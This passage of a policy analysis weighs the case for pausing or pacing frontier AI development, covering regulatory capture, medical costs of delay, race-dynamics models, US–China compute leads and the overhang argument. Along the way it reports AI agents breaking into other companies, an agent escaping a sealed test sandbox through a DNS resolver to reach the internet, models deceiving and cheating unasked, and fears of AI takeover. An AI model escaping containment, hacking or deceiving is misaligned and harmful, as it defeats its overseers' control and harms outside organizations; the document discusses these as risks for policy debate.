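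Less is known about what Chinese developers think. An engineer who worked on DeepSeek's V4.1 models rejected pacing because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*, which cites Nikkei Asia. He was not speaking for his company, but Chinese developers released 16 models in one month while Amodei was urging restraint. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Chinese AI experts again rejected calls to slow down in early December, saying that innovation should continue alongside safety work.

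### Rules that protect the largest companies

The DeepSeek engineer's worry has an American counterpart, which economists call regulatory capture. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler of the University of Chicago argued that an industry often obtains its own regulation and shapes it for its own benefit, whereas people had generally assumed that governments regulate to protect the public. A rule that keeps out newcomers is worth a great deal to each of a few established firms, so they lobby hard for it. The cost is spread over millions of customers, each of whom loses too little to fight it. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, approved no new major carrier in 40 years, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026).

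That column applies the theory to AI. A large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit, but a start-up may not be able to. Open-weight developers can't recall their models, so they might be unable to meet some safety rules. According to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, Bessent told a House committee that the large labs must not have regulatory capture "because that will stop innovation" and recommended more open models instead.

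David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, has argued against a slowdown for longer than most. In August he called a proposed body for testing models before release a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices where American drivers line up for licenses. He predicted that models would wait in line while China won, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026).

In September, when Amodei and Altman called for pacing, Sacks told them to "go ahead". In a post reproduced at length in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier and claimed that their lead was growing. He concluded that they could slow down without an antitrust waiver, a new approval process or evaluators to police competitors who were further behind. He also denied that METR, the likely evaluator, was independent of Anthropic. Demanding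 regulation in exchange for restraint, he wrote, would look like "blackmail". He thought slowing down was good business anyway, because customers want predictable models and a damaging cyberattack could expose the companies to huge lawsuits.

Sacks told the two leading developers to "agree not to build" superintelligence, a dare that uses their own claims against them. If they are pulling away from everyone else, neither has much to fear from a careless rival far behind. But each still has to worry about the other, and antitrust law might forbid two dominant companies from agreeing to hold back a product.

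The companies partly took him up on it and delayed some training that autumn without waiting for Washington. But they also kept asking for rules, which Sacks will see as confirming his suspicion. Amodei's November proposal addressed some of the objections by covering only companies at or near the frontier and leaving them open to lawsuits. It would exempt most start-ups, but an open-weight developer that reached the frontier would have to comply.

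Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval process. The European Union's strict liability rules start on December 9 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*) and will soon provide some evidence on how liability works. Liability gives a company good reason to prevent harms it could be made to pay for, but it is a much weaker deterrent against a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth or leave nobody to sue.

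### The same suspicion, the opposite conclusion

Many people who want AI restrained distrust the companies as much as Sacks does. *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* (2026), an opinion piece on the progressive site Common Dreams, accuses the government and large technology companies of using fear of China to sell Americans on the AI buildout. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) says a slowdown could help the leading companies by delaying stricter laws such as Sanders's bill, blocking smaller competitors, and providing an excuse if progress stalled. That last benefit looks unlikely now, since METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before.

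Sacks concludes from the companies' motives that government should not give them the rules they ask for. Sanders and Casar conclude from the same motives that Congress, rather than the companies, should decide how much risk the companies take.

Stigler's theory gives the campaigners some support. A leading company gains from a rule that it can meet and its rivals can't, but much less from a ban on what it most wants to build. Under a fixed limit on training, smaller developers could catch up to that limit. The Townhall column hints at a hidden interest, noting that the Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn also funds groups in the safety movement, but a halt to frontier training would be an unlikely way to protect his investment.

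Someone would still have to run a ban. Companies could try to capture the department that Sanders's bill would create, as they could any other. MIRI's treaty would put governments in charge, which raises a different concern, about government power. IGP argues that an effective pause would require "systematic surveillance and control" of computing worldwide. It also fears the militarization of AI and warns that national security claims put state power ahead of individual freedom, citing the US government's decades-long effort to keep strong encryption out of civilian hands.

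### What a delay would cost in medicine

A slowdown also postpones any benefits the delayed models would bring, most clearly in medicine. About 60 million people die each year, many of them from diseases that better treatments might prevent or slow. Amodei suggested in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. A coordinated slowdown would delay such progress more than a unilateral one, because no other developer would continue the work.

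As a rough calculation, suppose very generously that the next generation of AI would halve the world's deaths as soon as it arrived. Each year of delay would then lead to about 30 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, a one-year delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 30 million ÷ 8 billion, or just under 0.4 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to reduce it by nearly 4 points, and a thirty-year delay by more than 11.

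Someone who believes, as Amodei does, that an extra year or two could greatly reduce a serious risk can therefore accept the delay to medical progress from a short slowdown. A halt lasting decades, which MIRI thinks may be necessary, is much harder to defend on these numbers. If the risk of extinction is 10%, even eliminating it would not make up for thirty years of delay. The answer changes if future generations count too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, for a utilitarian who counts them, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth an enormous delay.

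Campaigners also point out that their proposals exempt narrow systems and medical technology, and doctors and researchers could keep using most existing models. Even if AI sped up drug discovery, new drugs would still need years of trials in people. The exemptions mean a pause would delay fewer medical advances, but it would still delay the largest ones if they would come from general systems that can do a scientist's whole job.

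### Doubts that AI would escape control

The dispute looks different to someone who thinks the danger is close to zero. "The robots are not going to be taking over the world," Trump told Huang, who also considers the risks overblown. Sacks is more moderate. In 2025 he called loss of control a legitimate worry but said people were hyping it far beyond the evidence, according to Freedom Bunker.

IGP has published research disputing that recursive self-improvement would produce an autonomous, all-powerful system. IGP noted in June that the disasters people feared in 2023 had not happened and that American unemployment was only 4.3%.

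There are good reasons to doubt a runaway. AI speeds up only the parts of research that it can do. If writing code took half the time in a project, a model that wrote it instantly would only double the pace, because the rest of the work would still depend on experiments, chips and electricity. A system that is brilliant at research also doesn't automatically control money, factories or armies. The acceleration METR estimated at Anthropic is consistent with these limits, but it could also be the early part of a runaway.

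The pacing companies reply that control can fail long before any system is all-powerful. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies using abilities they already had, and OpenAI disclosed this the month after IGP wrote. The absence of a catastrophe since 2023 is also weak evidence about models far more capable than any that existed then.

The worry extends beyond companies with something to sell. On September 14, the day Chinese officials were denouncing Amodei's essay, China released an updated safety framework written by an official standards body. The body warned that AI was showing a tendency toward recursive self-improvement and that its development might "exceed human anticipation and control", according to The Straits Times.

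## Would rivals overtake whoever paused?

Critics of a unilateral pause assume that a less careful rival would take the lead. How much harm that would do depends on three quantities, which an example with invented numbers helps to distinguish.

Suppose a careful developer is competing with a less careful one. Let *q* be the chance that the less careful developer leads when AI becomes dangerous, *c* the risk of catastrophe if the careful one leads, and *r* the risk if the less careful one does. The total risk is (1 − *q*) × *c* + *q* × *r*.

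| Illustrative case | *q* | *c* | *r* | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pauses | 20% | 10% | 20% | 12% |
| The careful developer pauses, makes its AI safer and loses ground | 50% | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |
| The same pause also moves rivals to take more care | 50% | 5% | 15% | 10% |

Pausing alone does slightly more harm than good here, although it halves the risk from the careful developer's own AI. The harm and benefit would be equal if *q* rose to about 47% instead of 50%. If rivals respond by taking more care, the pause is clearly worthwhile.

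Developers who refuse to stop alone expect *q* to rise steeply. Many campaigners doubt that the careful developer is much safer than the rest. If *c* were 18% and a pause halved it, the pause would lower the total risk from 18.4% to 14.5% even if the developer lost the lead half the time, and it would help until *q* passed 85%. People who fear a Chinese victory above all in effect assume a much higher *r*. With *r* at 40% and *c* back at 10%, the pause would do harm once *q* passed 31%.

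The effect on safety also depends on which rival overtakes the developer that pauses. Going by the Future of Life Institute's grades, safety would decline little if OpenAI or Google DeepMind overtook Anthropic, but it could decline much more if xAI or DeepSeek did.

### Two models of a race

In a real race, the three numbers affect one another. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that if people fear the winner could gain a decisive advantage, even responsible ones may cut corners. So the mere fear of a high *q* can raise *c*.

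*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how careful competing teams would be if each responded rationally to the others. Each team has a random level of ability to build AI, between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. It then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The result is a success with probability equal to the winning team's *s*, and otherwise a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

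Suppose every team knows how able the others are, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader's AI would be safe with probability *s*, the runner-up can win only by accepting a probability of at most *s* − Δ for its own. Staying behind is worth *s* × (1 − *e*) to the runner-up, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The two options are equally good when *s* = Δ/*e*, so that is the safest the leader can be without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it. If the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 1, its AI has only a 30% chance of being safe. Halving the enmity doubles that chance to 60%.

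The formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make disaster more likely in all these cases. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that disaster also becomes more likely when teams know where they stand in the race. Teams that know they are nearly level have much more reason to take risks than teams that know nothing. This complicates any agreement to slow down, since each side would want to know what the other has built.

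The percentages are far too high to take as forecasts, and the race model leaves out much of the present dispute. In the model, no team is inherently more careful than another, and none can persuade the rest to slow down. But it supports one of the developers' arguments, that a developer with a bigger lead can take more precautions without losing the race.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, come closer to the question of a pause. Most of them work at the Belgian university KU Leuven, and two at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In their model two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose whether to pause or race. The outcome depends on four parameters:

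- the capability gap between them, Δ
- the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0 (losing the race costs nothing) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
- the cost of losing control of superintelligence, *C*, as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely
- technological uncertainty, σ, about whether anyone can build superintelligence and who would get there first

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, a figure based on surveys of researchers, while a state that pauses and still wins causes none. Racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82% when σ is 0.1 and there is no gap.

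| Outcome | What the states do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Losing control would be so costly that racing isn't worth it |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each prefers a joint pause but will race if it expects the other to |
| Preemption | Both race | Each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | The frontrunner is likely to win anyway, and the laggard sees a chance to overtake |

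Let *P* be a state's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, *s* the 85% chance that a winner that raced avoids catastrophe, and *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. If its rival pauses, a state will also pause when *C* is at least *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1. If its rival races, the state will still pause when *C* is at least *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (exp(*B*) − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

With no gap, *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, those thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Two evenly matched states will race if they think losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in the Trust case, and above 8.9 both pause. The thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9 if the winner's advantage drops to 0.7, or to 0.8 and 2.2 if σ doubles. A government that accepted the 15% and thought loss of control meant extinction would presumably put *C* well above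 9. Governments that keep racing must doubt the 15%, doubt that loss of control means extinction, or not be choosing as they do in the model.

In a column in The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha applies the model to Amodei's September essay and calls the essay "a Subversion document", because Amodei expects China not to stop and wants export controls to hold it back. Sinha points out that in the model a laggard stops racing when its fear of catastrophe grows, and a shortage of chips doesn't produce that fear. He is right about the laggard's incentives, but a wider gap also makes the laggard less likely to win. A laggard that races against a paused frontrunner wins about 38% of the time if the gap, Δ, is 0.2, and about 3% of the time if it is 0.5.

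The same formulas put the total risk of catastrophe at 15% if both states race, about 12% if one of two evenly matched states pauses alone, and under 6% if a frontrunner with a gap of 0.2 does so. A lone pause always lowers the risk in this model, however often the rival overtakes, because Roussel and colleagues assume that a racing rival is no more dangerous than the pausing state would have been if it had raced. Developers who refuse to stop alone reject that assumption.

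The states also choose only once, and only between racing and a complete pause. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a third choice, to continue with more attention to safety, which is roughly what the companies now call pacing. They expect this choice to be rational in a narrow range of circumstances, and they expect that adding more states would leave less room for a pause.

### How long the leads are

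Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He has commercial reasons to care how these gaps look, but outside measurements roughly match his estimates.

Most of those measurements compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight ones. This is a fair stand-in for the gap between the United States and China, since Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models. The research group Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average, on an index that combines many tests. The difference in score was about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

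Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag in another way. For each major open-weight model, he counted how many days earlier the first closed model that scored at least as well had been released. Most lags were between two and six months. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in November 2026, was only 64 days behind.

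Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla calculates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so the gap would close if both rates held. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its report notes that the largest of them need more hardware than most people have.

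The choice of tests may explain some of this closeness. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, so the private results are probably more accurate. Raschka's method also ignores models that a developer has built but not yet released. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026, and in October it said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched them at exploiting software flaws (Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*). A Chinese developer therefore needed about eight months to come close in that skill.

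A general ranking can also hide what matters in a conflict. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but asks what the lead is supposed to be in. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other has AI running in more factories. He thinks a lead is dangerous when it lets one side do something the other can't counter, such as disabling the other's weapons through a cyberattack, and when it lasts longer than the gap between two product releases.

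If these estimates are about right, six weeks is roughly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. A six-month halt across the United States could use up all of the lead over China. It might use up less, because Chinese companies train partly on the output of American models and would have less to copy once the Americans paused. How much that would slow them is uncertain, and the developers don't mention it in their warnings.

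### The American advantage in computing power

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that counting months misses the main American advantage. In this analysis for the research group Forethought, Parrack assumes that pacing is good for safety and examines how much it would weaken national security. Pacing means running AI research below full speed, for instance by capping the computing power companies use for it, while they keep selling and using AI.

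Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and equates this advantage with a lead of several years. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the ratio at ten. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the US share of capacity at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of just over six.

More computing power lets a company run more experiments at once and use more AI systems as researchers, but research speeds up less than proportionally because some work has to wait for other work to finish. Parrack supposes that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research roughly 1.9 times as fast when their AI is equally capable.

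So an American company could match its counterpart's research speed with less than 30% of its own computing power. If it used twice as much computing power as its counterpart, the same square-root rule implies its research would be about 1.4 times as fast. It would keep pulling ahead and still have more than 40% of its capacity free for safety, security and customers.

Parrack also argues that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies, enough to set several AI defenders against every attacker. A steadier pace might not slow development much overall. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release, and it had to notify more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents. Time spent on security would also protect the lead, which is worth little if a rival can steal the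 model weights.

Parrack considers three objections, and other analysts' work bears on each of them.

China might pool its computing power when the United States can't. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one laboratory to match the Americans. When the largest American training cluster had about 100,000 chips, CSIS thought China could match it, but it also noted that by 2030 one frontier model might need millions, which would be far harder for China to assemble. If five American companies equally split their country's computing power, which is nine times China's, each would have 1.8 times as much as all of China. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, each company would do research only about a third faster than China, a much smaller lead than 9 to 1 suggests.

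Another objection is that export controls might fail while the United States slows down. CNAS (2025) expected the gap in AI capabilities to widen if the controls increasingly hindered China. Anthropic has described a scenario for 2028 in which the government leaves loopholes open and Chinese companies catch up. The American lead could shrink even with perfect controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that grid limits, slow permits and political opposition are holding back American construction while China mobilizes to close the gap.

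The last objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. This worry seems serious because nobody can measure the lead well enough to know exactly how long a pause could last before using it up. A government that believed it was 12 months ahead when it was really 6 could fall far behind before it noticed. At 1.9 times its rival's speed, an American company could make up a three-month deficit in a little over three months. But that speed assumes both sides have equally capable AI, and a country that had fallen behind would have worse AI doing its research.

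Mowshowitz accepts that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. But Parrack's argument doesn't extend to a full halt, because a company that has stopped its research makes no progress however many chips it owns. The argument also doesn't apply to one company that slows down alone, since its American rivals can buy the same chips.

### The companies that held back in 2026

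Anthropic's restriction of Mythos came first. Before June, only selected partners working on cyber defense could use the models. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* calls this the first time since GPT-2 in 2019 that a developer had withheld a new model from the public altogether. Anthropic's best public model during those months was Claude Opus 4.7, released on April 16. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a week later. Its best version scored 159 on Epoch AI's index and Opus scored 156, a difference well within the margin of error.

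Amodei says Anthropic lost much of its lead by withholding Mythos from customers, but the size of that lead is debatable. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz reports an analysis by the writer Ramez Naam in which Mythos moved Anthropic from well behind OpenAI to narrowly ahead. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether the comparison was meaningful. Either way, a rival had time to catch up in publicly available models. But Anthropic kept training other models while it withheld Mythos, so the case shows more about what a developer loses by delaying a release than about what it would lose by pausing development.

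By August both Anthropic and OpenAI had held models back, which gave rivals a chance to overtake them. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the industry to a motor race under a caution flag. Microsoft and Amazon didn't seem to want the lead, and their chief executives had both said they were comfortable letting others lead at the frontier. That is easier for companies that own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Siegler thought Google had fallen behind again.

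OpenAI then halted training for a second time. On September 20 an agent in a supposedly sealed test environment reached a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use, and sent queries through it to a public chatbot. One query was "What is the capital of France", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*. A staff member acknowledged the alarm within three minutes, but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, and more than two hours passed before someone stopped it by hand.

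OpenAI paused all training with tool use on its most capable models and said it would never resume training one of them. An OpenAI safety lead also said the company had stopped running its most capable models altogether until it had hardened its systems further (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). The company would restart only after showing that it had closed the gap in its network controls and making further attempts to break the system. A few days later, it canceled the release of a new model over safety concerns.

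Google announced no comparable halt. Logan Kilpatrick, a Google manager, said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. On October 28 the independent tester Artificial Analysis announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* that Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place on its index, although only selected users could try the model. About ten weeks earlier, Google had appeared to be falling behind.

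Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9. Google's fourth model, Gemini 4 Neon, came out on November 18. Artificial Analysis ranked it third overall at release, behind Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. Google said Neon ranked first as a coding agent. On December 3, Fable 5.2 had the highest score in Raschka's comparison, 368, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model.

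The two companies that had held back were therefore in first and second place again within two months of OpenAI's September halt. This counts against the developers' strongest warning, that a company that stops even briefly can't recover. It also supports a weaker version, since Google led for a while.

Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next model has not yet affected its competitive position. Its shares rose early on the day of the announcement and closed up 15.9%, according to WPXI.

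### Why these cases are weak tests

All these halts were short compared with the time it takes to develop a model. Google had presumably finished or nearly finished training its October models before OpenAI stopped in September, so it would probably have released them anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI had also done much of the work on their November models before or around the time of their own delays. The rankings that autumn mostly reflect decisions made months earlier.

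The halts were also partial. Anthropic withheld one model from the public in the spring and held back one pretraining run in the winter. OpenAI's September halt covered training with tools on its most capable models, and its announcement didn't rule out planning experiments or working on smaller systems. Both companies kept their customers, staff and chips. A company might lose some of each during the kind of long pause campaigners want, and Karnofsky's worry about fundraising and hiring is about such losses.

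Anthropic and OpenAI, each other's closest rivals, both slowed some of their work in the second half of 2026. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, estimated that OpenAI's safety problems had delayed it by about as much as Anthropic's six-week delay. If so, the two delays partly canceled out, and we can learn little from them about what would have happened if only one company had stopped. Companies also choose when to delay, and they are more likely to do it when it would do them little harm or when an incident leaves them little choice. Neither situation is typical of a pause that a government imposes.

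Even a clear change of leader would settle only part of the argument, because public rankings measure only the ability of released models. They don't show how careful the leading company is or whether it is using a more dangerous model internally. When Gemini 4 Carbon took first place, *q* in the illustrative example might have risen, but only if Google is the less careful developer, and the safety grades suggest that any difference is small.

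A much longer halt by one leading company while its rivals continued at full speed would be a better test, but no company has volunteered. The effect of Anthropic's current delay on its place in the rankings may not appear until well into 2027, because the stages after pretraining also take time.

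## Would the time gained make AI safer?

A developer that slows down gives up some of its lead to gain time. Dario Amodei's main complaint about the 2023 letter was that researchers could have done very little with that time. Models in 2023 could not act coherently as agents or do much deceiving, cheating or hacking. Amodei compared working on their alignment to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Models in 2026 can do all of these things and sometimes do them unasked, so researchers can now observe the failures they want to prevent.

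Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made a similar complaint in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She argued that engineers almost never get a complex system right on the first try, so they have to keep seeing how it misbehaves and correcting it. A pause, she said, would have left them testing ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4. She pointed to the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general system to experiment on and produced mostly theory, which she thought had helped very little.

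That history is a weaker argument against a pause now, because researchers would still have the models of 2026 and plenty of misbehavior to work on. Belrose also found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much better aligned. If it couldn't be, extra time to align it would have achieved almost nothing. After the break-ins of July 2026, few people would say that the alignment of the latest models has so little room for improvement.

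Campaigners reply that governments leave themselves little margin if they wait for dangerous models before stopping. In *How to pace the US frontier*, written in July 2026, the AI Futures Project was confident that governments should slow development sharply around the "Automated Coder" milestone, when a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. But the group warned that a government planning to act then might change its mind, or might not agree that AI had reached the milestone until it had already passed more dangerous ones.

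In September, Amodei called current models a gold mine for alignment research, but he also worried that a misaligned AI swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is right about both, researchers have about a year to study useful models before they could become catastrophic, unless someone extends that period. Paul Christiano, a veteran alignment researcher, also thought in November that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause until alignment and security were much better, according to Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

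Calero argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that a pause could also come too early, because nobody can tell in advance when safety work will be most valuable. A full stop before then would hold researchers at a less useful stage and keep them from finding out when the critical period begins. Calero prefers to slow AI with measures that governments can adjust, such as a cap that rises at a chosen rate or a tax that varies.

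### What companies would do with the time

According to The Indian Express, Amodei wants to use the time for alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), more testing, and what he calls "operational excellence", which means running a company's systems without careless mistakes. OpenAI's sandbox failure in September shows why avoiding such mistakes matters. A company can fix that kind of fault in weeks, but alignment research has no predictable schedule.

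A company could also use a slowdown to prepare its next big advance. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project suggests requiring developers to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

Regulators would struggle to enforce the safety share directly, because much research improves both safety and capabilities. Belrose considered alignment and capabilities "almost inseparable", and doubted that one could flourish while the other was on hold. The AI Futures Project would make companies publish the code and results of whatever they do with the safety share. A company that used it to improve its models would then fund the work alone but share the benefit with every competitor. However, companies might keep their best methods out of these experiments to avoid revealing them, which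 would make the safety research less relevant to the models they sell. The group would therefore start the share at about 5%, allow some exceptions to publication, and raise the share once the rule seemed to work.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, propose a milder policy in which the government would set thresholds for dangerous automation of AI research. A company that crossed one would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain that even this policy's benefits would outweigh its downsides.

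### The overhang argument

The best-known argument that a pause would make AI more dangerous is that AI capabilities would jump when it ended. Suppose governments ban training runs above a certain size. Chipmakers keep improving their chips, and companies keep buying them. Researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computation, and test these methods in runs small enough to be legal. None of this produces a much more capable model while the ban lasts. When it ends, developers use all the improvements at once and make several years of progress in months. The gap between what developers have built and what they could quickly build if the rules let them is called an overhang.

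Several people raised this worry in the 2023 debate, and Belrose set it out in detail. She expected the computing power a dollar buys to keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it had between 2006 and 2021, so it would grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. Existing models would also get stronger during the pause, because cheaper chips would let them spend longer on each problem. She thought most of the risk from misaligned AI came from sudden jumps in capability. Developers can use an older, well-tested model to help check a new one only if the new one is just a little stronger.

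Better algorithms would add more to the overhang than better chips. MIRI's researchers estimate that algorithms improve threefold each year, which would give a factor of nine over two years. Chips would add a factor of about 1.7 at Belrose's rate. Together, these gains would let the same budget pay for a training run effectively 16 times larger. Over the six months that the 2023 letter asked for, the combined factor would be only about two.

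AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for this to happen. First, the restriction has to end suddenly, or someone has to evade it. Second, progress has to be able to largely catch up with where it would have been without the restriction.

Whether progress can catch up after a pause depends on what else the pause stops. The 2023 letter did not ask for limits on chips, algorithms or smaller training runs, so a much longer pause of that kind would have built up a large overhang. But researchers need computing power to find out which ideas work. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simple model in which better algorithms depend on experiments, and experiments depend on chips. In the model, if computing power grows half as fast, so does the length of the tasks AI can do. On that view, a pause that also restricted experiments would slow algorithms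 too, and developers could not make up the lost research just by using their chips again. The model excludes by assumption one of the cases campaigners fear most, a takeoff driven by software alone, in which AI researchers keep finding better algorithms without more chips.

MIRI's draft treaty restricts algorithm research and small training runs as well as large ones, which should leave much less to catch up on. The moratorium on building data centers that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed earlier in 2026 would limit the supply of chips ready for use, but by itself it would let developers keep training with the data centers they already have. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht calls the moratorium one version of a pause and thinks it would probably backfire politically.

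Belrose expected a real pause to end abruptly. She thought political pressure to lift it would grow as other countries caught up, and nobody would have the patience for a careful schedule. She added that even a gradual end would leave developers with better hardware than they would otherwise have had at that stage. A regulator could allow for this by raising the limit more slowly, but only if politicians let it.

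The AI Futures Project supports an international slowdown but warns that unused chips are "dry tinder" that could set off a very fast takeoff if an agreement collapsed. Its *AI 2040* plan therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction". The danger would be small after a pause of several months but could be large after one long enough to solve a hard scientific problem. A government that expected a sudden jump in AI capabilities might then be afraid to end the pause at all.

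Under PauseAI's proposal, a pause would end only when developers knew how to build these systems safely, and a sudden jump in capabilities would then matter much less. The overhang argument therefore applies mainly to pauses that end before that point. Governments often abandon policies before they achieve their purpose, so anyone designing a pause has to plan for that.

### How much delay the 2026 measures buy

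The AI Futures Project has estimated how far Anthropic's recent steps would delay dangerous AI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduces the project's simulation, which predicts when AI will reach certain milestones as it takes over more of the research that improves it. The modelers tie the simulation to current data on how much AI speeds up programmers, how much revenue it earns and how long a task it can complete. They give the speedup the most weight, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), partly because it is clearer what speedup would amount to full automation of coding than what revenue or task length would.

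They then compare runs with and without a policy. Lifland reports the median delay to two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period before a new model may help build its successors | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
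| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

By the same method, Anthropic's six-week delay to one pretraining run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The figures for waiting periods rest on generous assumptions. Lifland assumes that the 60-to-90-day wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposed law would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could avoid much of the wait by improving its models in small steps. The 14-day estimate depends on the rule staying in force throughout the takeoff, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment.

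Delaying one run by 42 days sets Anthropic back only 2 or 3 days, because its staff and AI agents keep looking for better training methods while the run waits. When the run starts, it uses whatever they have found, so it gets further for each day of computing. A waiting period, by contrast, slows the research itself, and does so again with every generation.

Cutting computing power across all of a company's research has a far larger effect. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* uses a modified version of the same simulation to model a tenfold cut in the computing power for experiments, AI researchers and training. In the median case, progress from one milestone to the next takes about six times as long as it would at constant computing power, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

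The slowdown is less than tenfold because research effort falls by less than computing power does. If effort falls by a factor of *r*, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, the slowdown is (*r* × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β)). If improvements never get harder to find, β is 0 and the slowdown is *r*. As β rises, the slowdown approaches 10. With illustrative values of 4 for *r* and 1 for β, it is √40, or about 6.3.

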